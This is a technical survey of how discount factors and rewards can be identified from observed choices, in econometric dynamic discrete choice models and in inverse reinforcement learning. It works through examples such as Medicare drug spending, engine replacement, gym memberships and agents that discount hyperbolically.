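Abbring and colleagues prove the same for present bias, where every pair of β and δ fits the observed choices. The analyst therefore learns less than from choices between single dated rewards, which at least identify the ratio ln β/ln δ.

*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) reports that most studies fix the discount factor at an assumed value between 0.9 and 0.99, while those that estimate it often find lower values.

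### Rules that change only future costs

The analyst could assume that running a new machine pays the same at both dates. Then u is 1.386, and the equation gives δ = (1.386 − 0.575)/0.916 = 0.885. This is an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some observed variable, here the date, changes future payoffs but not current ones.

Finkelstein and colleagues studied Medicare Part D, the American prescription-drug insurance programme, in 2015. Patients paid 25 per cent of their drug costs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost from there to $5,726.

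Suppose two patients are each considering a $100 prescription in November and will need another in December, after which their spending totals reset. The first has spent $2,210 so far and the second $2,410. Both would pay $25 now. If the first patient buys, the December prescription also costs $25. If the second buys, total spending reaches $2,510 and the December prescription costs $100. Buying now therefore costs the second patient an extra $75 in December.

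A patient who ignores the future would treat the two situations alike. With linear utility, a patient who looks ahead would respond as if the November price had risen by 75δ dollars. If that patient cuts back as much as they would for a $60 price rise, the monthly δ is 0.8.

The exclusion restriction is that a prescription benefits the two patients equally in November. This could be wrong, since people who have already spent more may be sicker and need the drug more. They would then cut back less, and the analyst would underestimate δ.

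Abbring and Daljord also describe a study of reward points at petrol stations, where customers bought more often as they approached a reward. If points do not change the benefit of filling the tank today, the approaching reward must cause the increase, and the size of the increase is informative about the discount factor δ.

### Why one restriction can leave several discount factors

Many researchers have assumed that such a restriction determines δ. To check this, Abbring and Daljord derive an equation in which δ is the only unknown. Suppose action 1 has the same payoff in states x and y. Subtracting the log odds in y from those in x cancels that payoff, so the remaining response, R, can come only from differences in expected future payoffs.

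Let m be the list of −ln p₀ for all states, which measures how much it is worth to have a choice in each state instead of having to take the reference action. Let Q₀ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the reference action. For each possible next state, take the amount by which action 1 raises its probability in x, compared with the reference action, and subtract the same amount for y. If Δ is the list of these differences, then

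R = δ·Δm + δ²·ΔQ₀m + δ³·ΔQ₀²m + …

The first term covers the next date, the second the date after that, and so on. The data determine everything in the equation except δ.

The right side need not rise steadily with δ, so more than one value may solve the equation. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, with three states and R = 0.040, both δ = 0.34 and δ = 0.95 solve it. The difference in future value between the two states is 0.118 at δ = 0.34 but only 0.042 at δ = 0.95, because later consequences offset earlier ones. Multiplying each difference by its δ gives 0.040. An analyst who searched only the usual range above 0.9 would report 0.95 and miss the other solution.

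Unless both R and the first term are zero, the solutions for δ are isolated points, and only finitely many lie below any bound less than 1. Abbring and colleagues later proved that there are at most as many solutions as states. The restriction therefore set-identifies δ, and the set sometimes has only one member.

A second restriction can remove the false solutions. In another example, one equation holds at δ = 0.17 and 0.90 and the other at 0.07 and 0.90, so the true value must be 0.90. But this requires nearly perfect data. When Abbring and Daljord changed the choice probabilities by amounts too small to show at two decimal places, the solutions moved to 0.16 and 0.91 for one equation and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other. No value now solves both, and the closest pair of solutions, 0.16 and 0.25, is far from the true value. They suggest reporting every δ that nearly solves both equations, which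 here means 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91.

An exclusion restriction also makes the model testable, because without one the model fits any record of choices. If no δ between 0 and 1 solves the equation under the restriction, some assumption is false.

### Problems with a single answer

Rust (1987) analysed how Harold Zurcher, the manager of a bus fleet, decided when to replace engines. Replacement resets the mileage to zero, whatever it was before. If replacement is the reference action, every term after the first therefore disappears, leaving R = δ·Δm. This equation has one solution for δ as long as Δm is not zero.

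Suppose that a bus moves up one mileage level each month, and that the manager replaces the engine in 6 per cent of buses at the first level, 10 per cent at the second and 20 per cent at the third. Running costs are assumed to be the same at the first two levels. The log odds of keeping the engine are ln(0.94/0.06) = 2.752 at the first level and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.197 at the second, so the difference, R, is 0.554. Buses kept at the first and second levels move to the second and third respectively, so Δm is −ln 0.10 + ln 0.20 = 0.693. Dividing R by Δm gives δ = 0.80 per month. Abbring and Daljord warn that assuming equal running costs at different mileages may be questionable for real buses.

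The later terms also disappear in stopping problems. For example, if a firm gets nothing after leaving a market, the value of leaving does not depend on the firm's state. More generally, if the effect of today's action vanishes once the agent has taken the reference action ρ times in a row, the equation is a polynomial of degree ρ in the discount factor, so at most ρ discount factors solve it.

For a firm that can re-enter the market, whether we can infer δ from its choices depends on entry costs. If entering and leaving are free, the firm can maximise each period's profit separately, so its choices contain no information about δ.

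In some problems, only one discount factor δ solves the identifying equation even though the effects of an action never disappear completely. In Abbring and Daljord's model of women's employment, work builds experience and time away erodes it. Novices and women with some experience receive the same current payoff, but the second group is closer to a higher wage and has experience to lose. The right side of the equation rises steadily with δ, so only the true value of 0.80 solves it.

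Magnac and Thesmar obtained a single value of δ in 2002 with a different restriction. They compared taking action 1 now and the reference action next with taking the reference action both times. The agent chooses freely after either sequence. They assumed that the difference in value between the two sequences is the same in states x and y. Subtracting the log odds in y from those in x then cancels this difference and leaves R = δ·Δm. This gives δ = 0.31 in the example where a restriction on payoffs gave two values, 0.34 and 0.95.

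Their assumption is hard to defend in most applications because it combines current payoffs with values the agent expects later. Abbring and Daljord find it hard to think of natural experiments that satisfy it, apart from special cases such as stopping and renewal, where it amounts to a restriction on current payoffs. Researchers have nevertheless cited the result to support ordinary exclusion restrictions. Patrick Bayer and colleagues, in a study of where people choose to live, assumed that a neighbourhood's past amenities help predict its future but do not affect residents today. That assumption narrows δ to a finite set but does not guarantee a single value.

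### Adding present bias

In a paper written in 2020 and posted in 2025, Abbring and colleagues extend the method to sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agents. With two unknown discount factors, the analyst needs at least two exclusion restrictions, and they must cover enough dates.

Suppose there are three dates, 0, 1 and 2. At date 1 only one date remains, and the agent gives it the weight βδ. A restriction at date 1 therefore determines the product βδ, but no number of restrictions at that date can separate its parts. A restriction at date 0 gives

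R₀ = βδ·[A + βδ·B + (δ − βδ)·C].

The data determine three effects of today's action: A is its effect on the value of having a choice at date 1, B is its effect on date 2 if the agent takes the reference action at date 1, and C is its effect on date 2 if the agent acts as usual at date 1. If the analyst knows βδ and C is not zero, this equation has one solution for δ. Dividing βδ by δ then gives β.

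With more dates, the equations become polynomials of higher degree in βδ and δ. If two restrictions apply at dates with r and s dates still to come, Bézout's theorem implies that at most r × s pairs of β and δ satisfy both, unless the polynomials have a common factor. In a problem with no last date, the limit is the square of the number of states.

These results assume that the analyst knows the choice probabilities exactly. In the three-date equation, δ appears separately from βδ only in the last term, which is often small because an action today usually affects the state two dates later less than it affects the next one. Suppose βδ = 0.4, A = 0.5 and B = C = 0.1. An agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 then has R₀ = 0.220, and one with β = 0.44 and δ = 0.9 has R₀ = 0.236. When choice probabilities are near one half, this changes the gap in choice probability between the two states by about 0.4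 percentage points. Even if everything else were known, the analyst would need about 125,000 observations in each state for that change to be twice its standard error.

Abbring and colleagues simulated a three-date model with six states, a million agents, β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. With the exact choice probabilities, their method recovered both parameters. They then drew 100 data sets from the same model. The estimates of β and δ spread out across these data sets, but their product stayed close to 0.4. When they fitted an exponential model to such data, the estimated discount factor was 0.40. An analyst who assumes exponential discounting would therefore estimate βδ well but mistake it for δ, the long-run discount factor.

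They attribute the imprecision to the indirect way exclusion restrictions capture preference reversals, which define present bias. If the analyst sets β to 1, one restriction determines δ, and the payoffs follow. If the second restriction then fails, the agent must have reversed a preference, but the reversal appears as a mismatch between two equations that each involve a whole sequence of expected choices. An agent whose payoffs change over time can also appear to reverse preferences without present bias.

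Abbring and colleagues therefore recommend looking for people who restrict their own later options, as some participants in the work experiment did. They knew of no formal result that uses such evidence to identify dynamic discrete choice models.

### The dispute over naive agents

Before this work, Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, had studied agents who may be partly naive. Their model has a third parameter, the present bias that the agent expects of its future selves. They applied the model to women's decisions about mammography and reported evidence of both present bias and naivety. In the version published in 2015, they claimed that, with enough exclusion restrictions, almost every data set the model can generate identifies all the parameters.

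Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that Fang and Wang's identification claim has no content. The restrictions give more equations than unknowns, and a theorem from topology then implies that almost all conceivable data sets fit no parameter values. Data that the model can generate belong to the tiny set of exceptions to which the theorem does not apply, so it does not support Fang and Wang's inference that the parameters that generated the data are the only ones that fit.

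Two simple models illustrate the mistake. In the first, two measurements both equal an unknown a. Most pairs are impossible, but (3, 3) identifies a as 3. In the second, three measurements all equal a₁ + a₂. Again, most data sets are impossible, but (3, 3, 3) could come from 1 and 2 or from 0 and 3. Both models meet Fang and Wang's definition of identification, yet the second never identifies its parameters. Abbring and Daljord also point out that the proof doesn't check a necessary condition, though the claim would still fail if it did.

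The comment refutes the proof without showing that the parameters are unidentified. Abbring and colleagues think Fang and Wang's model may well be identified, but their own method doesn't cover naive agents because it uses observed choices to infer what an agent expects to do later, and a naive agent's expectations differ from its later choices.

Two results from 2019 show that data can uniquely identify time preferences in narrower settings. Aprajit Mahajan and colleagues, who studied the demand for insecticide-treated bed nets, proved point identification for partly naive agents in a three-period model with a particular set of exclusion restrictions. Daljord, Denis Nekipelov and Minjung Park showed that when one action ends the decision process, the data identify the whole discount function, even if the analyst doesn't assume a particular family of discount functions.

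### Using changes over time

Newer work uses changes in choices over time to learn about discounting. Liu and Lin (2026), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, assume that payoffs and transition probabilities stay constant, but assume nothing about the value of the future after the last observed date. In one example, firms decide whether to repair a machine.

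| Probability of repair | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in good condition | 0.2515 | 0.2719 | 0.3363 |
| Worn machine | 0.5767 | 0.6023 | 0.6726 |

Without repair, a machine in good condition is worn at the next date with probability 0.25, and a worn machine stays worn with probability 0.75. Repair lowers both probabilities by 0.20.

For a machine in good condition, the log odds of repair at date 1 minus those at date 2 equal −0.1057, and those at date 2 minus those at date 3 equal −0.3051. Payoffs are the same at every date, so they cancel, and each difference equals −0.20δ times a change in the value of a worn machine relative to a good one. Two dates are not enough to identify δ, because a larger δ with a smaller change in value would fit equally well.

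The third date helps because successive changes in value are linked. The earlier change equals a part that the analyst can calculate from the repair probabilities, −0.1021, plus 0.50δ times the later change. The factor 0.50 is the difference between 0.75 and 0.25. Substituting for both changes gives

−0.1057 = δ·[−0.20 × (−0.1021) + 0.50 × (−0.3051)] = −0.1321δ,

so δ is 0.80. Problems with more states may need more dates. If the choice probabilities do not change over time, every δ fits, as in the original non-identification result.

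The method needs a great deal of data. Liu and Lin ran simulations with seven dates, four states and a true δ of 0.8. Even with a million independent histories in one of the more informative designs, their estimates of δ had a typical error of 0.055. The error rose to 0.305 when they fitted a longer form of the equations and left out the conditions for the last dates.

*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) uses changes over time to identify both β and δ for a sophisticated agent. With J states, the method requires at least 3J − 1 dates, J − 1 pairs of actions or states with equal payoffs, and enough variation in choices. In simulations with five states, 16 dates and 10,000 agents, the estimates averaged 0.890 for δ (true value 0.9) and 0.830 for β (true value 0.85).

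Tsubota calls this good performance, but the standard errors were 0.152 for δ and 0.197 for β, compared with 0.012 and 0.004 for the two payoff parameters. An analyst with one such data set could not distinguish β = 0.85 from no present bias.

In *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Schiraldi and Levy study problems in which past choices change the available options or the agent's tastes. They consider exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

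### Margarine buyers and Iowa farmers

Daljord, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Xinyao Kong estimated a weekly discount factor from American households' margarine purchases. In their model, households tend to stay loyal to the brand they bought last, so a household that looks ahead would hesitate to become attached to an expensive brand. The exclusion restriction is that a rival brand's price helps predict future prices but does not affect the benefit of buying a given brand today. With four brands and prices sorted into 30 bins, the model has 120 states and 3,400 usable pairs of states.

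The estimated weekly discount factor was 0.41. Taken literally, a household gives a payoff four weeks away less than 3 per cent of its full weight. Laboratory estimates for money are much higher, and nobody who discounted everything this steeply would save for a holiday. A more plausible explanation is that shoppers rarely think about how buying margarine today will affect their later habits. Abbring and colleagues applied their model of present bias to the same purchases, but the posted paper omits the results because the data are proprietary.

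Hao and colleagues use weaker assumptions, such as that payoffs rise with profitability. In the example of the new machine, if the analyst knows only that the payoff from running it is no higher at date 0 than at date 1, then 0.575 + 0.916δ is at most 1.386, so δ is at most 0.885. An equality would give a value for δ instead of a bound. The method can identify δ without setting the payoff of one action to zero.

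Hao and colleagues applied this approach to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. Planting corn affects what the field will yield next year, so the choice depends partly on how much the farmer cares about later harvests. If payoffs rise with market profitability, the discount factor for a group that planted corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time lies between 0.681 and 0.848. This corresponds to an annual discount rate between 18 and 47 per cent, well above what most studies assume. A tenant who might lose the land next year would also give little weight to later harvests, so the range may reflect insecure tenure as well as impatience.

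These estimates also depend on the assumed distribution of the shocks. Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showed that without an assumption about the distribution's shape, every discount factor between 0 and 1 again fits the data, even if the analyst knows the form of the payoff function.

The agent's beliefs matter just as much. The standard model assumes that margarine buyers know how prices move and that patients know when their insurance will stop paying. A patient who has never heard of the $2,510 limit will not cut back before reaching it, and the analyst will conclude that the patient ignores the future. Yonghong An and colleagues use two of Liu and Lin's equations, but assume a discount factor and solve for the agent's beliefs about the future.

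## Inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour when its discounting is unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning counterpart of dynamic discrete choice. The analyst watches an agent act and tries to infer its reward function, which gives the reward for each action in each state. Stuart Russell described the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published early algorithms for it in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward function that would make them behave well.

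Skalse and Abate point out that a reward function that reproduces an agent's behaviour is enough to imitate it, but helping a person requires one that matches what the person wants. Most methods fix the discount factor in advance, which may be harmless for imitation but can lead to bad advice.

### The noisily rational agent

An agent that never makes mistakes reveals little about its rewards. If it always exercises, the analyst learns that exercising is worth more than going home, but not how much more. The agent might even be indifferent between all actions, since any behaviour would then be optimal.

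Researchers therefore usually assume that the agent is noisily rational, which means that it takes better actions more often but sometimes errs. In state s, the probability of action a is proportional to

e^(Q(s, a)/λ),

where Q(s, a) is the reward for a plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ is the amount of noise. If λ = 1 and exercising is worth one unit less than going home, the agent exercises 27 per cent of the time. An analyst who knows λ can work backwards from the 27 per cent to the one unit.

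*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies a version in which the agent accounts for its own future randomness. This version is mathematically equivalent to the economists' model with extreme value shocks.

### Potential shaping

Choice frequencies depend only on the differences between the values of actions in the same state. The analyst can therefore raise or lower all the values in a state together without changing the predicted behaviour. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a change to the rewards that does this, called potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state and replaces each reward r with

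r + δ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Skalse and Abate's gym example shows how this works. Suppose for now that the agent discounts exponentially with δ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 once the agent has bought the membership and 0 otherwise.

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | −1 | 8 |
| Go home without buying | 0 | 0 |
| Exercise | −16 | −26 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −10 |
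| Enjoy the benefit | 30 | 30 |

Buying and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9 under the original rewards and 8 − 23.4 + 24.3 = 8.9 under the shaped ones. Buying and then going home is worth −1 under both. The agent makes the same choices in both cases, including the same mistakes.

The two reward functions stop being equivalent when δ changes. With δ = 0.5 and the original rewards, an agent that bought the membership would not exercise, because −16 + 15 is less than 0. It therefore does not buy. With the shaped rewards, the same agent buys the membership, because buying and then going home is worth 8 − 5 = 3.

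Cao and colleagues prove that for a given environment and δ, potential shaping accounts for all the ambiguity. With n states and k actions, the analyst has to find n × k rewards. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they provide only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, one potential for each state. If π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, every reward function that fits has the form

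r(s, a) = λ·ln π(a|s) + v(s) − δ·E[v(next state)],

where v can be any function of the state and turns out to be the agent's value of being there.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward λ·ln π(a|s), which assumes that the agent places no value on the future. Cao and colleagues note that one form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a widely used method, tacitly makes this assumption.

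Economists reached the same conclusion about field data, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result about potentials to both Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) recommends adding a restriction to identify a single reward function, such as fixing the reward of one reference action in every state.

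### Two discount factors or two environments

More varied data can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that when two agents have the same rewards but different, known discount factors, the agents' combined behaviour usually determines the rewards up to a constant, which does not affect their choices.

In the gym example, suppose the analyst subtracts Φ from the rewards for both actions available after buying. To keep behaviour unchanged, the analyst must add 0.9Φ to the reward for buying for an agent with δ = 0.9, and 0.5Φ for an agent with δ = 0.5. Only Φ = 0 satisfies both conditions, so the analyst can no longer change the rewards in this way.

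In general, the two agents give one equation for each action in each state, and the unknowns are the two agents' values of each state. The equations determine the rewards only if actions affect what happens next in sufficiently varied ways. If the discount factors are nearly equal, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can cause large errors in the rewards.

The same theorem covers agents with equal discount factors in sufficiently different environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the analyst design the environments for an agent that makes no mistakes. If the analyst can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another, a few experiments determine the rewards up to scale and a constant. Cao and colleagues need only two environments because the analyst can also infer the sizes of differences in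 value from their agent's mistakes.

Observing one agent in one environment can be enough to identify its rewards if there is a known last date and the rewards do not change over time. The agent has fewer steps left as that date approaches, so its behaviour at different dates resembles that of agents with different horizons. Suppose the outcome of each action is certain, the agent can stay in its starting state, and it can reach any other state within d steps. Then d + 1 dates are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant if the analyst knows δ and the reward at the end.

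### Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents

All these results assume exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate were the first to work out what behaviour reveals about the rewards of agents that discount in other ways. They define noisily rational versions of the resolute, naive and sophisticated agents. These three types choose in the same way under exponential discounting, but with any other discount function the analyst has to decide which type the agent is.

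A resolute agent keeps to the preferences it had at the start, so its behaviour in a state can depend on when it gets there. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent with hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 can take a reward of 2 at once or 3 one step later. At date 0, the options are worth 2 and 1.5, so it takes the 2. At date 2, they are worth 2/3 and 3/4, so it waits.

Artificial agents can be designed to be resolute. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports training hyperbolic agents to play Atari games, with the date included in their observations. Agents whose weights kept them consistent over time scored 16 per cent higher on average than otherwise similar inconsistent agents.

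An analyst may struggle to tell a resolute agent from one that does not discount but whose rewards shrink over time, because both assign the same value to every plan. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies rewards that change over time and narrows the possible explanations by assuming, for example, that the rewards rarely switch.

Sophisticated agents raise a different problem, because their behaviour can depend on how they break ties. Suppose exercising in the gym example has a reward of −15 instead of −16. After buying, a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 is then indifferent between exercising and going home. Before buying, it values the membership at 1.5 if it expects to exercise and at −1 if it expects to go home. Both buying and not buying are therefore consistent with sophistication. Skalse and Abate resolve this by assuming the agent chooses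 between tied actions with equal probability. Buying is then worth 0.25, so the agent buys.

### What their behaviour leaves undetermined

Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of naive and sophisticated agents also leaves one free number for each state. They call the resulting changes to the rewards naive and sophisticated potential shaping. These changes have no general formula, but an analyst can calculate them by working backwards from the end. An exact result for resolute agents remains an open problem because their behaviour depends on the date.

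In the original gym example, the naive agent values buying at 1 more than going home, while the sophisticated agent values it at 1 less. Once they have bought, both value exercising at 1 less than going home. Very different rewards produce the same differences:

| Rewards | Buying | Exercising | Later benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards of both agents | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Alternative for the naive agent | 1 | −1 | 0 |
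| Alternative for the sophisticated agent | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Going home is worth 0 in every row. Under the alternative rewards, the naive agent likes owning a membership, slightly dislikes exercise and gets nothing from being fit. It still buys the membership and goes home, and it makes mistakes exactly as often. An analyst could not tell the two explanations apart from any record of behaviour in this environment, even if they knew the discount function and that the agent was naive.

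Analysts usually get a single answer by setting the reward of one action in each state to zero. Here, an analyst who did this would pick the wrong row. Enjoying the benefit is the only action available after exercising, so the benefit would have to be zero, and the analyst would report that the agent does not value fitness.

### Using the rewards with another discount function

Suppose an assistant learns rewards from the naive agent and then plans on its behalf with δ = 0.9. The data support two different recommendations equally. Under the true rewards, exercising after buying is worth −16 + 27 = 11, so the assistant recommends going to the gym. Under the alternative rewards, it is worth −1, so the assistant recommends going home.

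Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is nearly universal. Their Theorem 9 applies to any episodic environment, meaning one that always ends within a fixed number of steps, in which the agent's choice affects the chance of reaching at least one later state. If the observed agent and the planner give different weights to a reward one step away, then for any true rewards, other rewards fit the agent's behaviour equally well but lead to different behaviour under the planner's discount function.

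The reason is the same as for exponential shaping. Suppose the analyst adds the same large amount c to the reward for every action in a state that the agent's earlier actions make more or less likely. Choices within that state don't change. To keep earlier choices the same too, the analyst reduces the reward for moving there by c times the agent's weight on a one-step delay. If the planner uses a different weight, the two changes no longer cancel, and a large enough c reverses the planner's choice.

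Theorem 8 covers discount functions that agree about a one-step delay but differ over longer ones. For these, Skalse and Abate guarantee only that the problem arises in some environments, and the gym is one of them. A planner with δ = 0.5 gives a one-step delay the same weight as the hyperbolic agent does, but gives a two-step delay a weight of 1/4 instead of the agent's 1/3. The planner would not buy the membership under the true rewards but would under the naive agent's alternative rewards.

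Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone cannot adequately capture the preferences of agents that discount non-exponentially. Their theorems apply more broadly, to any mismatch between discount functions, including one between two exponential agents. Non-exponential agents are a special case because people who want to help them often have reason to use a discount function other than the agent's own. For example, O'Donoghue and Rabin's standard is to serve a quasi-hyperbolic person's long-run preference, which removes β. This changes the weight on a one-step delay from βδ to δ, so Theorem 9 applies.

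If the helper keeps the agent's discount function, type and environment, the ambiguity causes no harm, because all the rewards that fit give the same behaviour. The theorems also assume that the analyst knows the discount function and how actions lead to later states. Skalse and Abate restrict the theorems to episodic environments because hyperbolic weights sum to infinity, so total value may have no limit in a problem that never ends.

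### Assuming the wrong discount factor

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that common methods are guaranteed to infer rewards with the right optimal behaviour only if the analyst assumes exactly the right discount factor. It added that a small error in the discount factor would presumably lead to similar behaviour.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) showed that if potential shaping leaves the modelled behaviour unchanged, even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor does not guarantee a small error in the inferred rewards.

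Suppose the gym agent's δ is 0.90 and the analyst assumes 0.89. If a reward function fits the behaviour under 0.89, adding 8,900 to the reward for buying and subtracting 10,000 from the reward for each action available after buying gives another that fits just as well. But at the agent's true δ, these changes make buying worth 100 less. The true value of buying and exercising is 8.9, so an agent with the new rewards would stay at home.

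This is a worst case. A method that favours small rewards would not select changes of 10,000, which would limit the error. But that limit comes from the analyst's preference for small rewards, since the behaviour fits both reward functions equally well.

### Estimating discount factors together with rewards

An analyst who observes several agents may be able to estimate their discount factors instead of assuming them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study experts who have the same rewards but different, unknown discount factors. They give the example of intensive care doctors who take patients off ventilators at different speeds. Doctors who take a more aggressive approach give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition, which corresponds to a lower discount factor.

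For any assumed set of discount factors, each expert's behaviour gives one equation for each action in each state. The unknowns are the shared reward for each state and each expert's value of each state. With k actions and n states, each additional expert adds k × n equations but only n unknowns and one more discount factor. Wrong discount factors are therefore less likely to satisfy all the equations as the number of experts grows.

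Yao and colleagues tested this in three small simulated environments with three experts each. In one, experts choose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. The researchers tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. In all three environments, only the true combination allowed any reward function to reproduce the experts' behaviour.

Yao and colleagues tried inferring rewards from two experts with unknown discount factors in one environment, and two experts were not enough to identify the reward function. For every pair of discount factors they tested, exactly one reward function fitted the experts' behaviour, up to a constant. An analyst who assumed the wrong pair would have found a perfect fit and no sign of a mistake. About 40 per cent of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. Cao and colleagues' theorem for two agents therefore depends on knowing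 the discount factors.

The search used the experts' exact choice probabilities. If these were estimated instead, sampling error would generally prevent even the true discount factors from fitting perfectly. The analyst would then have to accept approximate fits, so more combinations would pass.

Yao and colleagues also developed two practical methods, one for experts who make no mistakes and one for noisy experts. A direct extension of Ng and Russell's approach sometimes gave several experts the same discount factor, so the method for error-free experts looks for rewards that keep their behaviour clearly distinct. In one environment it estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1, which ranked the experts correctly by patience but were not the true values. The estimates in the other environments also ranked the experts correctly. The learned rewards mostly worked well on new tasks,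 but the method for noisy experts did worse in one environment.

The method assumes that experts share the same rewards, which limits what an analyst can conclude about people. If one doctor moves faster than another because she worries more about the side effects of ventilation, an analyst using this method would attribute the difference to impatience. Yao and colleagues leave the case where experts differ in both rewards and horizons to future work.

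### Choosing a horizon for accuracy

An analyst who wants only to imitate the agent may do better with the wrong discount factor. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a lower discount factor reduces overfitting when data are scarce. They bound how much worse the learned behaviour can be than the expert's, judged by the expert's true rewards and discount factor. If the expert's discount factor is δ₀ and the analyst uses a lower one, δ′, the loss is at most

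2R/(1 − δ′)² · √(ln(nM/η)/(2N)) + R(δ₀ − δ′)/[(1 − δ₀)(1 − δ′)].

Here R is the largest reward, n the number of states, N the number of observed actions and η the permitted probability of failure. M is the number of different behaviours that could be optimal under δ′. The square-root term measures the error from limited data, and it grows as δ′ rises. The other term measures the loss from planning with too low a discount factor, and it disappears when δ′ = δ₀. An intermediate δ′ may therefore give the smallest total.

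The bound is too loose to predict the best δ′ in practice. With δ₀ = 0.99 and δ′ = 0.9, the bound's term for the lower discount factor is already 90R, while no behaviour can lose more than 100R.

The overfitting argument also needs a strong assumption. Xu and colleagues claim that M is 1 when δ′ = 0 and grows as δ′ rises. This holds if all the candidate reward functions agree on the best immediate action in every state. If the analyst knows nothing about immediate rewards, any behaviour is optimal for some reward function even at δ′ = 0, and lowering δ′ does not reduce M.

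The experiments by Xu and colleagues are more persuasive. They used four simulated tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99. Two were grids of 100 and 225 squares with a few rewarded goals, and in the other two the rewards depended on nearby objects. They ran two standard methods with different discount factors and counted the states in which the learned behaviour differed from the expert's.

The best value of the discount factor δ′ was below 0.99 in all four tasks, for both methods and every amount of data. With limited data, raising δ′ usually reduced errors at first and then increased them sharply. The best δ′ was high when data were very scarce, because a longer planning horizon helped predict what the expert would do in states missing from the data. It fell with a moderate amount of data and rose again when data were plentiful.

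An analyst can find a good δ′ by cross-validation. Xu and colleagues learned rewards from 80 per cent of the data at each of 20 discount factors and kept the factor whose rewards best predicted the remaining 20 per cent. This worked almost as well as choosing δ′ with knowledge of the expert's behaviour in every state, and clearly better than using the true discount factor of 0.99.

The chosen δ′ should not be read as an estimate of the expert's patience, since in these tasks it was consistently too low.

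### Separating preferences from irrationality

Everything so far assumes that the analyst knows how the agent turns rewards into behaviour, except perhaps for its discount factor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without this knowledge. They describe behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, the procedure the agent uses to choose actions given its rewards. The analyst sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

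Any behaviour fits many pairs of a reward function and a planner, the process that turns rewards into choices. Someone who buys a gym membership and never exercises may be a naive hyperbolic agent who values fitness, or a rational agent who likes owning a membership. A more extreme possibility is that the agent wants the opposite of what it seems to want and always chooses the worst action by its own standards.

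Observing the agent in more environments can't rule out the last explanation, because an agent that minimises the reversed rewards behaves exactly like one that maximises the original rewards in every environment. Amin and Singh could identify rewards from several environments only because they assumed that the agent chose optimally.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to separate the true pair of planner and rewards from others that would lead to very bad decisions on the agent's behalf. Reversing the rewards and making the planner minimise them instead of maximising them barely lengthens the description, so an analyst who compares explanations by length would have little reason to reject the reversed pair.

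A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, adds that two accounts of a person's preferences can make identical predictions but imply opposite actions for someone trying to satisfy those preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs normative assumptions, which cannot come from observation alone. For example, the analyst might assume that people usually do not pursue the opposite of what they want, or that the regret they express is evidence about their values.

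Evans and colleagues had already proposed a method that makes assumptions of this kind. It explicitly models agents that may have false beliefs or inconsistent time preferences, including hyperbolic discounting. The analyst gives each combination of rewards, beliefs and biases a prior probability, calculates how likely it was to produce the observed choices, and updates the probabilities.

Suppose the analyst thinks it 80 per cent likely that the gym member is a naive hyperbolic agent who values fitness, and 20 per cent likely that they are an exponential agent with δ = 0.9 who just likes owning a membership. The first explanation uses the true rewards, and the second uses the alternative rewards given for the naive agent in the table. Both predict the original behaviour equally well, so observing it does not change the probabilities.

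A new option can help distinguish the two explanations. The gym offers a contract that costs 0.5 more than the membership and commits the person to exercising. The naive agent values the contract at −1.5 − 8 + 10 = 0.5, so it would usually sign. The other agent gets 0.5 from the membership after the extra charge and loses 0.9 from having to exercise, a total of −0.4, so it would usually refuse. With noise λ = 1, seeing the person sign raises the probability of the first explanation from 80 to 86 per cent. This works because the analyst considered only two explanations. A planner that always pursued the opposite of its rewards could also explain the signature, and only the prior rules it out.

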